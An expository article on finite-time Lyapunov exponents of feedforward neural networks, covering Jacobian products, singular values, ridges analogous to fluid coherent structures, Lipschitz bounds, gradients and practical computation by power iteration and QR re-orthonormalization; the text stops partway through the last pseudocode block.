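# Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of neural networks

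## What a finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures in a layered network

A finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which a tiny change to a system's starting state grows or shrinks over a fixed span of time. The concept comes from dynamical systems theory, which studies how states evolve according to a rule. In a neural network, the starting state is an input, such as an image, and the layers take the place of time. The exponent then measures how sensitive the network's response is to small changes in that particular input.

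### Layers as steps of time

A feedforward network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a sequence of layers. Every layer applies the same kind of operation:

x(ℓ) = g( W(ℓ) x(ℓ−1) − θ(ℓ) )

The index ℓ numbers the layers. The input is x(0), or simply x, and x(ℓ) lists the values of the neurons in layer ℓ. The entry in row i and column j of the weight matrix W(ℓ) sets how strongly neuron j of the previous layer drives neuron i. The layer subtracts θ(ℓ), a list of one threshold per neuron, from the weighted inputs and then applies the activation function g to each result separately. Common choices for g are tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without g, the network would reduce to a single matrix and a single list of thresholds, however many layers it had.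 A network of depth L has L hidden layers, in the simplest case each with the same width of N neurons. An output layer, number L + 1, produces the answer. Training adjusts the weights and thresholds until the answers fit a set of labelled examples.

A layered network computes layer ℓ from the values of layer ℓ−1 and no earlier layers. It is therefore a dynamical system in discrete time, where the present state and the rule determine the next state, and we can treat ℓ as time. Each input traces out a trajectory x(0), x(1), x(2), …, and we can ask whether the neighbouring trajectories of two similar inputs move apart or closer together as they pass through the network.

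### The classical exponent and its theorem

The classical Lyapunov exponent measures how fast nearby trajectories separate in a system that runs forever. If two trajectories start a very small distance δ apart and are roughly δ·exp(λn) apart after n steps, then λ is the exponent. A positive λ means the trajectories separate exponentially, which is one of several competing definitions of chaos.

The lecture notes *Multiplicative Ergodic Theorems* (Quas, 2016) work through a one-variable example, the map that takes a number x between 0 and 1 to 4x(1 − x). One step multiplies a small gap around x by the size of the map's slope there, 4|1 − 2x|. Over many steps the slopes multiply, so their logarithms add, and the Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average of these logarithms along the trajectory. For almost every starting point that average is ln 2, about 0.693, so a small gap typically doubles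 at each step. Quas checks this prediction with the starting points 0.3 and 0.3 + 10⁻³⁰. Fifty doublings would give a gap of about 1.13 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is within an order of magnitude of the true gap after fifty steps, 3.44 × 10⁻¹⁶. The prediction must eventually fail, because after a hundred doublings the gap would exceed 1, the length of the whole interval. Lyapunov exponents describe the growth of infinitesimal changes, so they predict the growth of a real perturbation only while it stays small.

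With more than one variable, growth depends on direction, and matrices replace the slopes. The basic result about long products of such matrices is the multiplicative ergodic theorem, which goes back to *A multiplicative ergodic theorem. Characteristic Ljapunov, exponents of dynamical systems* (Oseledets, 1968). *Notes on the Multiplicative Ergodic Theorem* (Filip, 2017) introduces it with repeated coin tosses, where each head multiplies the product by a fixed matrix A and each tail by a fixed matrix B. Just as the law of large numbers describes how often each matrix turns up, Oseledets' theorem describes what the product does to a vector.

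Quas's version of the theorem requires square matrices of the same size, and the logarithm of their norm must have a finite average. The source that generates them must be stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change with time, and ergodic, meaning that one long run samples all of its behaviour. There are then fixed numbers λ₁ > λ₂ > … > λₖ, the Lyapunov exponents, which are the same for almost every run. A vector in general position grows at the rate λ₁. Vectors grow more slowly only if they lie in a particular smaller subspace, where the rate is at most λ₂. Within it is a still smaller subspace where the rate is at most λ₃, and so on. These subspaces differ from run to run. The theorem does not give the speed of convergence to the exponents, so it cannot show whether ten steps are enough to approximate them.

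### Stopping at the last layer

A network with ten layers has no long run, and the finite-time version simply leaves out the limit. Let J(x), the input-output Jacobian, be the matrix of derivatives of a chosen layer's values with respect to the input, taken at the input x. The chain rule makes it a product with one factor per layer. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular directions. The largest of them, the expansion Λ₁(x), is the greatest factor by which a tiny change to x can grow, and the input direction that achieves this growth is the stretching direction. If the chosen layer is the last hidden one, the maximal exponent is

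λ₁(x) = (1/L) ln Λ₁(x).

Growth by a factor of 100 over 10 layers gives an exponent of ln(100)/10, or about 0.46 per layer, which means that each layer multiplies the change by about 1.58 on average. The same growth over 20 layers gives an exponent of 0.23. Because the exponent is a per-layer average, two networks of different depth can have equal exponents but very different total sensitivity. The other singular values give the other exponents in the same way. Quas sketches a proof of Oseledets' theorem in which these quantities, the logarithms of the singular values divided by the number of steps, converge to the classical exponents.

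Many texts start instead from the Cauchy-Green tensor, JᵀJ, whose eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of J, so an exponent computed from its largest eigenvalue needs an extra factor of ½. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026) correctly defines the exponent in terms of the size of the Jacobian, but omits the ½ from a later formula that uses the tensor's eigenvalue. That formula gives exponents twice the correct value.

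One consequence of giving up the infinite-time limit is that the exponent depends on the input as well as the system. Quas's map shows this most clearly after a single step, when the rate is 0.47 at x = 0.3, 1.16 at x = 0.1 and −2.53 at x = 0.49, although the long-run rate for typical starting points is 0.693. Even after fifty steps, the trajectory from 0.3 has an average rate of about 0.669. This dependence is useful for studying networks because the exponent can be plotted over the space of inputs.

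Kuehn and Wöhrer remark that the choice of initial perturbations hardly matters in infinite time but can change finite-time exponents considerably when the time is short. The choice of input units has the same effect. If a ten-layer network receives pixel values rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1, Λ₁ is 255 times as large per rescaled unit as per original unit, and λ₁ is higher by ln(255)/10, or 0.55. This shift is larger than the whole rate in the example of hundredfold growth, yet it does not reflect any property of the network. It would vanish in an infinitely deep system, but at the depths people use, the sign of an exponent means little without the units of the input.

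### Ridges in moving fluids

Fluid dynamics researchers faced the problem of limited time earlier. Ocean currents never repeat exactly, and measurements of them cover a few days or weeks. Haller (2015), in *Lagrangian Coherent Structures*, points out that standard concepts such as stability and chaotic mixing have no mathematical meaning for such data because they are defined over infinite time. Researchers instead compute a field of finite-time exponents. They let the flow carry a particle from every point for a fixed time and record how far initially adjacent particles have separated. According to Peacock and Haller (2013), in *Lagrangian coherent structures*, Raymond Pierrehumbert and Huijin Yang pioneered plots of these fields about twenty years earlier, and in 2001 Haller proposed interpreting the ridges in the plots as lines that organize the flow.

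Those lines are the Lagrangian coherent structures. "Lagrangian" means following individual particles rather than watching fixed points in space. A coherent structure is a line of fluid, or a surface in three dimensions, that repels or attracts its neighbours more strongly than any other line nearby. Peacock and Haller illustrate this with a round blob of dye in a flow with two vortices. A repelling line runs through the blob when it is released, and the flow later stretches the two halves along opposite sides of an attracting line.

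*A dynamical systems approach to unsteady systems* (Shadden, 2006) introduces the subject with a pendulum. If the pendulum is pushed a little too weakly, it swings back, but a slightly harder push sends it over the top and it keeps turning. A curve of starting states, called the separatrix, divides the two kinds of motion. Two starts on the same side of the curve have broadly the same future, while two starts on opposite sides soon part, however close they are. The exponent is therefore high along the curve, and the direction of greatest stretching runs across it. Kuehn and Wöhrer state this formally as the condition that, at each point of a repelling structure, the direction perpendicular to the structure is the leading eigenvector of the Cauchy-Green tensor.

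Shadden, Lekien and Marsden (2005), in *Definition and properties of Lagrangian coherent structures from finite-time Lyapunov exponents*, defined coherent structures as ridges of the exponent field. Shadden compares such a ridge to a path from which a hiker steps down on either side, with the steepest drop at right angles to the path. The definition made computation easy but was too broad, and Peacock and Haller warn that exponent ridges give both false positives and false negatives. Shear is a known cause of false positives. Where two bodies of water slide past each other, neighbouring particles separate quickly along the dividing line, which produces a ridge even though they don't move apart across it. Haller (2011), in *A variational theory of hyperbolic Lagrangian Coherent Structures*, instead defined the structures as the surfaces that repel or attract most strongly, and gave criteria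 for finding them from the Cauchy-Green tensor.

Another objection from fluid dynamics applies less to networks. Peacock and Haller note that a good deal of fluid can cross an exponent ridge, although Shadden, Lekien and Marsden had estimated that little does when the ridge is sharp and the time is long. Haller attributes the problem to computing ridges for successive time windows, each with a later start, and then treating them as a single moving object. A classifier's trajectories all start at the input layer, so there is only one window and no series of ridges to combine, but false positives are still a problem.

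### What changes when the system is a network

Researchers had applied Lyapunov exponents to recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step, before anyone mapped them for feedforward classifiers. Kondo, Sunada and Niiyama (2021), in *Lyapunov exponent analysis for multilayer neural networks*, treated a multilayer classifier as a discrete-time dynamical system and used finite-time maximal exponents to study how it separates its inputs. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2024), in *Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents of Deep Neural Networks*, added the analogy with fluids and looked for coherent structures in input space. Kuehn and Wöhrer have since applied the method to neural ordinary differential equations, where depth is continuous.

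Storm and colleagues list four ways in which a feedforward network differs from textbook dynamical systems. The mildest is that the map changes at every layer, because each layer has its own weights, which makes the system non-autonomous. It therefore has no fixed points or periodic orbits to serve as reference points. Unsteady fluid flows lack them too, which is why researchers began using finite-time exponents to study those flows.

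The number of neurons can also change from layer to layer. Oseledets' theorem, as Quas states it, concerns square matrices of one size, whereas the Jacobian of a network is usually rectangular. Rectangular matrices also have singular values, so λ₁ is still defined, but some of the other exponents may not be finite. If 784 pixels feed a layer of 20 neurons, at least 764 independent input directions have no effect on that layer to first order, and the corresponding exponents are minus infinity. Comparing lengths between layers of different width is also partly a matter of convention. Duplicating every neuron in the layer where the Jacobian ends increases all distances there by a factor of √2 without adding information, which over ten layers adds 0.035 to the exponent. Fluid researchers find attracting structures by running the flow backwards, but a layer that narrows has no inverse, so in general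 only repelling structures have a counterpart in a network.

Before training, a network's weights are usually independent random numbers. For that case, Storm and colleagues invoke the multiplicative ergodic theorem, by which the maximal exponent converges, as depth increases, to a value that does not depend on the input. Training fits the layers to the data and to one another, so they are no longer independent draws from a common distribution. The limit of infinite depth then has no obvious meaning, because adding a thousand layers to a trained classifier would make it a different classifier. Storm and colleagues find that the exponent of a trained network still depends on the input even when the network is very deep. "The" Lyapunov exponent of such a network is therefore an average over some set of inputs, and it can be near zero even if the exponents at particular inputs are large and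 positive.

ReLU has slope 0 for negative numbers, slope 1 for positive ones and no slope at zero. A ReLU network therefore divides the input space into patches. On each patch, the same neurons are active and the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so the Jacobian and the exponent are constant. The exponent jumps at the edges. A ridge is defined by the exponent's slope and curvature, which are zero inside a patch and undefined at its edges. A plot can still show a band of patches with high exponents, but the formal theory of ridges does not cover it. For this reason, Storm and colleagues used tanh in their main experiments. It makes the network's map differentiable, like the flows in which researchers first found coherent structures.

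## Composing the Jacobian layer by layer

A network's finite-time exponents are computed from its input-output Jacobian J(x). The chain rule gives this matrix in terms of each layer's weights and the slopes of its activation functions.

### One factor per layer

Let b(ℓ) = W(ℓ)x(ℓ−1) − θ(ℓ) be the list of numbers that enter the activation function in layer ℓ, so that x(ℓ) = g(b(ℓ)). If neuron j of the previous layer changes by a tiny amount, the i-th entry of b(ℓ) changes by w_ij times that amount, and the activation function multiplies the result by its own slope at that point. The derivatives across one layer are therefore

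∂x_i(ℓ)/∂x_j(ℓ−1) = g′(b_i(ℓ)) w_ij(ℓ).

The slope of neuron i multiplies the i-th row of the weight matrix. In matrix form, the result is D(ℓ)W(ℓ), where D(ℓ) is the diagonal matrix of the slopes g′(b_i(ℓ)).

Across two layers, a change in input j reaches neuron i of layer 2 through every neuron m of layer 1. The chain rule multiplies the two derivatives along each route and adds up the routes, which is exactly the rule for multiplying matrices. Repeating the step for every layer gives

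J(x) = D(L)W(L) ··· D(2)W(2) D(1)W(1).

The first layer's matrix is the rightmost factor because it acts first on a perturbation. Each entry of J is a sum over all routes from one input to one neuron of the last hidden layer. A network with ten hidden layers of 20 neurons has 20⁹, or 512 billion, routes per entry, and multiplying the matrices adds up their contributions without listing them.

In a linear network, every slope is 1 and the Jacobian is the same product of weight matrices at every input. A nonlinear network's weights are also fixed after training, but its slopes depend on b(ℓ), which depends on x. J therefore depends on the input only through the matrices D(ℓ). The thresholds also affect J only through D(ℓ), because they shift the point at which each neuron's slope is evaluated.

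The slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²(b), is 1 at b = 0, 0.42 at b = 1, 0.07 at b = 2 and 0.01 at b = 3. A tanh neuron with a large positive or negative b is saturated, meaning its output is near 1 or −1 and hardly responds to small changes in b. For ReLU, the diagonal of D(ℓ) contains only zeros and ones, so D(ℓ) zeroes the rows of W(ℓ) that belong to inactive neurons. Neither function has a slope above 1, so any expansion must come from the weights.

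Mehlig's lecture notes *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) point out that the slope matrices of an untrained network are not independent of one another, even if the weight matrices are, because the slopes in one layer depend on the weights of all the layers before it. This complicates treating J as a product of random matrices.

### Singular values and two sets of directions

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix, square or rectangular, as J = UΣVᵀ. The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the columns u₁, u₂, … of U are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of the layer where J ends. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values Λ₁ ≥ Λ₂ ≥ …. Together they satisfy

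J vᵢ = Λᵢ uᵢ.

A tiny step along the input direction vᵢ becomes a step along the output direction uᵢ, and its length is multiplied by Λᵢ. A tiny sphere of inputs around x becomes an ellipsoid whose half-axes point along the uᵢ and have lengths proportional to the Λᵢ.

The vᵢ are the right singular vectors and the uᵢ are the left ones. For an image classifier, v₁ has one entry per pixel, so a plot of it shows the pattern of pixel changes that the endpoint responds to most. The vector u₁ has one entry per neuron at the endpoint and describes the response. The stretching direction is v₁, not u₁. Its sign is arbitrary because v₁ and −v₁ are stretched equally, and if Λ₁ = Λ₂, it is not unique even up to sign.

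The Cauchy-Green tensor JᵀJ contains the singular values and input directions of J. The squared length of a perturbation δx after passing through the layers is |Jδx|² = δxᵀ(JᵀJ)δx, and substituting J = UΣVᵀ gives JᵀJ = VΣ²Vᵀ. Its eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of J, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values Λᵢ². The left singular vectors cancel out, so computing the output directions requires J itself or JJᵀ.

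*Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) calls the full list of exponents, λᵢ = (1/L) ln Λᵢ, the finite-time Lyapunov spectrum. When J is square, their sum is the rate at which small volumes grow or shrink, because the product of the singular values is the absolute value of the determinant. The gap between the first two exponents measures how strongly a single direction dominates. In the two-dimensional classifiers of Storm and colleagues, Λ₂ falls exponentially with depth while Λ₁ levels off on the ridge, so a deep network of this kind passes on essentially one direction of change there.

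### A two-layer example

A network with two tanh layers of two neurons each, zero thresholds, and W(1) = W(2) = diag(2, 0.5) doubles the first coordinate and halves the second in each layer before applying tanh. At the origin every b is zero and every slope is 1, so J is the product of the weight matrices, diag(4, 0.25). The exponents are ½ ln 4 = 0.693 and ½ ln 0.25 = −0.693. They add up to zero, so a small disc of inputs around the origin keeps its area as it becomes an ellipse 16 times as long as it is wide.

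At x = (0.5, 0) the first neuron of layer 1 receives b = 1 and has value tanh 1 = 0.762 and slope 0.420. The first neuron of layer 2 then receives b = 1.523 and has slope 0.173. The first entry of J is therefore 0.173 × 2 × 0.420 × 2 = 0.291. The second entry is still 0.25 because the second neuron in each layer receives zero. The maximal exponent is ½ ln 0.291 = −0.617. The same calculation at other points on the first axis gives the following values.

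| Input x | First neuron's slopes in layers 1 and 2 | J(x) | λ₁(x) | Stretching direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1, 1 | diag(4, 0.25) | 0.693 | first axis |
| (0.25, 0) | 0.786, 0.470 | diag(1.479, 0.25) | 0.196 | first axis |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.420, 0.173 | diag(0.291, 0.25) | −0.617 | first axis |
| (1, 0) | 0.071, 0.081 | diag(0.023, 0.25) | −0.693 | second axis |

Suppose the sign of the first output decides the class. The decision boundary is then the line x₁ = 0, along which λ₁ stays at its peak value of 0.693 and the stretching direction is perpendicular to the line. This is the simplest form of a ridge on a decision boundary, and it arises because saturation on either side reduces the sensitivity to x₁. Past x₁ ≈ 0.53, saturation makes the network less sensitive to x₁ than to x₂, even though both layers shrink the second axis.

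The peak coincides exactly with the sign change because the thresholds are zero. If the first neuron of layer 2 had a nonzero threshold, its output would change sign at an input where the corresponding neuron of layer 1 is not at its steepest, and the peak would move off the boundary.

The factors in this example hold only locally. Shifting the input from the origin to (0.5, 0) moves the first output from 0 to 0.909, a factor of 1.82. This differs from the local factors of 4 at the start of the path and 0.29 at its end because it is the average of the local factors along the whole path.

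### Alignment between layers

If W(2) instead rotates its input by 90 degrees before doubling the first coordinate and halving the second, its largest singular value is still 2. At the origin, however, layer 2 now halves the direction that layer 1 doubles and doubles the direction that layer 1 halves. The product J is therefore just the rotation, so both singular values are 1 and both exponents are 0.

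For any two matrices, ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖‖B‖, where ‖·‖ is the largest singular value, also known as the spectral norm. The product of the layer norms is therefore an upper bound on Λ₁, and it is 4 in both versions of the example. Equality requires that the leading output direction of each layer match the leading input direction of the next. One way to measure the shortfall is the quotient ‖AB‖/(‖A‖‖B‖), which *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) analyses for random matrices. If q(ℓ) is this quotient for layer ℓ and the product of all the layers before it, then

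λ₁ = (1/L) [ Σ ln ‖D(ℓ)W(ℓ)‖ + Σ ln q(ℓ) ].

The first sum runs over all layers and measures how strongly each can stretch. The second runs from layer 2 to layer L, is never positive, and measures how much stretching is lost to misalignment. In the rotated example at the origin, each of the two layers contributes ln 2 and the misalignment contributes ln ¼, so the total is zero.

Partial alignment gives intermediate values. Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MSign*, define the alignment of A and B in a product AB as the absolute cosine of the angle between the leading output direction of B and the input direction that A stretches most. They prove that ‖AB‖ is at least ‖A‖‖B‖ times this alignment. If the rotation in the example is 45 degrees instead of 90, the alignment is 0.707, so Λ₁ at the origin must lie between 2.83 and 4, and its actual value is 2.99. At 90 degrees the true value is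 1, but the lower bound is zero and gives no information.

Ren and colleagues extend the bound to any number of layers, with the alignments of neighbouring layers as the only new ingredient. That theorem is false. Its proof needs the alignment between a layer and the *product* of all earlier layers, but it substitutes the alignment with the one layer just before. Three layers are enough for a counterexample:

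- The first layer doubles one input direction, sends it to the diagonal 45 degrees above the horizontal, and removes everything else.
- The second multiplies horizontal components by 2 and vertical ones by 1.8.
- The third responds only to the diagonal 45 degrees below the horizontal, with a factor of 2.

Both neighbouring pairs have an alignment of 0.707, so the theorem gives a lower bound of 4 on the expansion. The true expansion is 0.4, because the second layer hardly turns the vector and the third layer barely responds to it. The theorem was prompted by the observation that alignment rose before gradients exploded in a small language model. That observation does not depend on the proof, but alignments between neighbouring layers cannot replace the Jacobian of the whole network.

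Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, calculate the effect of misalignment in an idealized case where one singular value dominates each weight matrix and the leading singular vectors of different layers are random and independent. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Activation slopes between 0 and 1 can increase the overlap by suppressing neurons that contribute with the wrong sign, but even the best choice of slopes raises it only to 1/π. Each activation layer between two weight matrices therefore reduces the Jacobian's norm by a factor of about 3 relative to the product of the weight matrices' norms, so for five weight matrices that product is about a hundred times too high. The overestimate is smaller for real layers because their first singular values are less dominant, and training can also align the layers.

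### Gradients, matrix norms and the Lipschitz constant

Much of the literature on sensitivity uses other names for quantities closely related to Λ₁. In the simplest case, the endpoint has a single output, and the Jacobian is one row, the transpose of the output's gradient with respect to the input. The row's only nonzero singular value is its length, so Λ₁ is the gradient norm and the stretching direction is the direction of the gradient. With several outputs, Λ₁ is the largest gradient norm of any unit-length linear combination of them.

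The Frobenius norm of J is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, or equivalently of its squared singular values. *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision* (2024) notes that it can stand in for the spectral norm and often takes less compute. If J has r nonzero singular values, the Frobenius norm lies between Λ₁ and √r Λ₁, so an exponent computed from it is too high by at most ln(r)/(2L). This error approaches zero as depth grows, but it can reach 0.15 for ten layers of 20 neurons. At the origin of the aligned example, the Frobenius norm gives an exponent of 0.694 instead of 0.693. In the version with the 90-degree rotation, it gives 0.173 instead of 0 because it counts both directions.

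A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number K such that the distance between any two outputs is at most K times the distance between their inputs. For a differentiable network defined on the whole input space, it equals the supremum of Λ₁(x) over all inputs. The exponent at one input therefore gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and the product of the layer norms gives an upper bound. In the two-layer example, the upper bound is 4 for both versions. The aligned network's Lipschitz constant is 4, since Λ₁(x) reaches that value at the origin, but the rotated network's is only 1.

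Finding the true Lipschitz constant is much harder than computing an exponent at a given input. Scaman and Virmaux prove that it is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two layers of weights, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. The product of norms is easy to compute, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular bound for large networks, though often a very loose one.

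Scaman and Virmaux measured how loosely the product of the layer norms bounds the Jacobian norm. They trained ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer to fit a function of two variables, so that they could search a grid of inputs for the largest Jacobian norm. With four layers, the largest norm they found was 6.56, and the product bound was 33. With ten layers, the values were 17.1 and 19,248, which correspond to per-layer exponents of 0.28 and 0.99. An improved bound for the ten-layer network, which allows for misalignment between neighbouring layers, was 2,463, still more than a hundred times the largest norm on the grid. A claim about sensitivity based only on layer norms can therefore be wrong by orders of magnitude, and the error tends to grow with depth.

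Activation functions also have Lipschitz constants, and some published values are wrong. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects two that earlier papers had given as 1. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, has a constant of ¼, its maximum slope. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, has a constant of ½. Moving the endpoint from the logits to the probabilities therefore at least halves Λ₁ at every input.

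### The same product in backpropagation

Training adjusts each weight according to the derivative of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Backpropagation computes these derivatives from the last layer to the first. Let c be the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the values of the last hidden layer. The chain rule gives the derivatives with respect to the values of layer ℓ as

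W(ℓ+1)ᵀD(ℓ+1) ··· W(L)ᵀD(L) c.

With ℓ = 0 this is Jᵀc, so the forward pass uses J and the backward pass uses its transpose, which has the same singular values but with the left and right singular vectors swapped. The derivative with respect to the weight w_mn(ℓ) is the product of the m-th entry of the list above, the slope of neuron m, and the value x_n(ℓ−1) of the neuron that feeds it.

A maximal exponent of −0.5 over 20 layers means Λ₁ = e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. A gradient passing back through those layers shrinks by at least that factor, whatever its direction, so the early layers barely learn. This is the vanishing-gradient problem. With an exponent of +0.5, the gradient can grow by a factor of up to 22,000, which is the exploding-gradient problem. It grows that much only if c points along the leading left singular vector, but when the exponent is large, an explosion is likely for an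 error in a general direction too. In recurrent networks the product has one factor per time step, and *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020) attributes their vanishing and exploding gradients to these long products.

The correspondence is inexact at layer 1, because J includes W(1) but the gradient for that layer's weights passes back only through layers L to 2. For example, dividing W(1) by 1,000 and multiplying the inputs by 1,000 lowers Λ₁ by a factor of 1,000, but changes neither the network's outputs nor the gradient that arrives at layer 1. To diagnose a training problem, it is therefore safer to start the product at x(1) than at the input.

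Mehlig's notes illustrate this with a chain of single neurons, where each factor is a number, g′(b)w. The logarithm of the product is a sum, which is approximately normal by the central limit theorem if the weights are independent random numbers. Its spread grows with the number of layers, so the product is unlikely to stay near 1, and different layers learn at very different speeds. The notes also report gradients, averaged over 100 runs, for networks with four hidden layers of 30 sigmoid neurons trained to recognize handwritten digits. Layers closer to the input had smaller gradients for about the first 20 passes through the data, after which even the first layers began to learn faster. The random-weight argument does not cover that later stage, because the trained weights are no longer independent.

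### Slips in published formulas

Several works that define these quantities contain small errors, which matter to anyone who copies a formula into code. The most consequential is the missing ½ already mentioned, in equation 2.9 of the preprint by Kuehn and Wöhrer. At the origin of the aligned example, this error gives 1.386 instead of 0.693. Their equation 2.4, which uses the norm of J, gives the correct value. Just before equation 2.9, they also set the stretching factor of a repelling structure to the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ, which is 16 in this example, instead of its square root, 4.

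Panahi and colleagues intend Λ to be the raw expansion and use it that way in their theorems, but their definition already includes the logarithm and the division by the number of layers, so a reader who follows it literally takes the logarithm twice. Mehlig's notes describe the growth of perturbations using the eigenvalues of J, but they should use the singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 4) and (0, 0) has only zero eigenvalues but stretches one direction fourfold. The notes' formula for the exponent is correct, including the ½. The notes also give the maximum slope of the sigmoid as ½, which should be ¼.

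The backpropagation formula of Storm and colleagues includes the slopes of the last hidden layer twice, once in the initial error term and again in the matrix D(L) that follows it. Code based on it would give gradients that are too small in every earlier layer whenever neurons in the last hidden layer saturate. Comparing the code's gradients with those from automatic differentiation exposes such errors, even on a network as small as the two-layer example.

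## Computing the exponents in practice

Automatic differentiation, the software technique behind backpropagation, applies the chain rule to a program step by step. It can compute the Jacobian as well as the gradient, so one rarely needs to code the product of slope and weight matrices by hand. Errors can still come from differentiating the wrong function or mishandling the singular values afterwards. To calculate the exponents soundly, one first fixes the endpoint, the norm and the number of layers to divide by, then chooses the inputs, computes the exponents and checks the results.

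### Decisions to make first

A Jacobian computed up to the last hidden layer can end before or after that layer's activation function, and the choice changes the exponent. In the example with two tanh layers, the exponent at the input (0.5, 0) is −0.617 if the Jacobian includes the last tanh. If the Jacobian stops just before it, the calculation omits the tanh's slope of 0.173, so Λ₁ rises to 1.68 and the exponent becomes +0.259.

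The Euclidean norm is usually used at both the input and the output. Some people prefer the root-mean-square size of the entries, which does not grow with the number of coordinates. For a 16-layer network that takes 784 pixels to 20 neurons, switching to it multiplies Λ₁ by √(784/20), or about 6.3, and adds 0.115 to the exponent.

The natural divisor is the number of layers from the input to the endpoint, which is L for the last hidden layer and L + 1 for the logits. Panahi and colleagues count the conversion to probabilities as one more layer, so they divide by L + 2 when the endpoint is the probabilities.

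Supporting a claim about accuracy on new data requires computing the exponents at test inputs, while mapping them requires a regular grid of inputs. In either case, the network should be in evaluation mode before the first calculation, for reasons explained under the failures below.

### The full Jacobian

The direct method is best for a small network. In the pseudocode, `f` is the network up to the endpoint and `layers` is the divisor.

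```
J = jacobian(f, x)              # one row per output, one column per input
s = singular_values(J)          # largest first
return ln(s) / layers
```

Automatic differentiation computes one row of J per backward pass in reverse mode, or one column per forward pass in forward mode. With 784 input pixels and 20 neurons at the endpoint, the full Jacobian takes 20 reverse passes or 784 forward passes. The singular value decomposition of an m × n matrix takes on the order of mn·min(m, n) operations, about 300,000 here, which is negligible. This method gives every exponent and both sets of singular vectors, with no need to check convergence. Vock and Meisel (2026), in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, obtain the Jacobian this way for classifiers with nine hidden layers of 1,000 or 1,600 neurons.

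Taking the eigenvalues of the 20 × 20 matrix JJᵀ is a shortcut that squares the singular values and so halves the number of usable digits. In single precision, rounding error obscures any singular value below about 1/3,000 of Λ₁.

Memory limits the computation of full Jacobians. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed them for language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The Jacobian of one block is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which takes 67 megabytes in single precision. Keeping every matrix for 1,000 inputs and 32 blocks would take about 2 terabytes. The computation was possible only because they passed a single token (a word or part of a word) through each block in isolation. With a context of 16 tokens, each block's Jacobian would have 256 times as many entries and take 17 gigabytes.

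### Power iteration

Power iteration finds Λ₁ and the stretching direction without storing J. It needs Jacobian-vector products, Jv, and vector-Jacobian products, Jᵀu. Jv is the first-order change at the endpoint for a step along v, and forward-mode differentiation computes it in one pass. Backpropagation computes Jᵀu if it starts from u instead of the derivatives of the loss. Each product takes a small multiple of the compute of an ordinary forward pass.

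```
v = random input direction of length 1
repeat
    u = jvp(f, x, v)            # J v
    growth = length(u)
    w = vjp(f, x, u)            # transpose of J, times u
    v = w / length(w)
until ln(growth) stops changing
return ln(growth) / layers, v
```

Each step multiplies v by JᵀJ and rescales it. If the starting vector is c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, where the vᵢ are the right singular vectors of J, each step multiplies cᵢ by Λᵢ² before rescaling, so the ratio c₂/c₁ is multiplied by (Λ₂/Λ₁)². If Λ₂ is half of Λ₁, the error in the direction falls by a factor of 4 per step, and the error in the estimated growth falls by a factor of 16 because it depends on the square of the directional error.

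At the origin of the two-layer example, Λ₂/Λ₁ is 1/16, so a starting vector at 45 degrees to the stretching direction comes within 0.22 degrees of it after one step. At (0.5, 0), the ratio is 0.86, and the vector is still 2.7 degrees off after ten steps, although the exponent is correct to within 0.0002.

Depth often speeds convergence, because Λ₂/Λ₁ equals exp(−L(λ₁ − λ₂)). In a 16-layer network, a gap of 0.2 between the first two exponents gives a ratio of 0.04, and the directional error falls about 600-fold per step. The error in Λ₁ also has a bound that does not depend on the gap. The estimate is never too high, because |Jv| cannot exceed Λ₁ for a unit vector v. After k steps, the estimate of ln Λ₁ is too low by at most ln(1/|c₁|)/(2k + 1), by the log-convexity of the moments of Λᵢ² with weights cᵢ². A random starting vector over 784 pixels typically has |c₁| near 1/28, so ten steps leave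 an error of at most 0.16 in ln Λ₁, or 0.01 in the exponent of a 16-layer network.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) used ten iterations per estimate on small language models with contexts of 16 tokens. For a model of width 768, the same bound is about 0.22 in ln Λ₁ if the start is random. This is minor for an exponent averaged over 12 blocks but applies in full to the exponent of a single block.

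### Re-orthonormalization through the layers

In a deep network, multiplying all the layer matrices together and then decomposing the product to compute several exponents loses the small singular values. Each multiplication turns the columns of the product further towards the direction that grows most, until they differ only by a relative amount of about Λ₂/Λ₁. Double precision carries about 16 digits, so once this ratio falls below 10⁻¹⁶, the columns hold no information about the second direction and the computed Λ₂ is rounding error. If λ₁ exceeds λ₂ by 1 per layer, Λ₂ is lost after about 37 layers in double precision and 17 in single precision.

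The standard remedy tracks k vectors and makes them orthonormal (perpendicular and of length 1) after every layer. It uses the QR decomposition, which factors a matrix into a matrix Q with orthonormal columns and an upper triangular matrix R.

```
Q = k perpendicular input directions of length 1
total = k zeros
for each layer up to the endpoint
    V = layer_jvp(Q)            # slopes times weights, applied to every column
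    Q, R = qr(V)
    total = total + ln(absolute diagonal of R)
return total / layers
```

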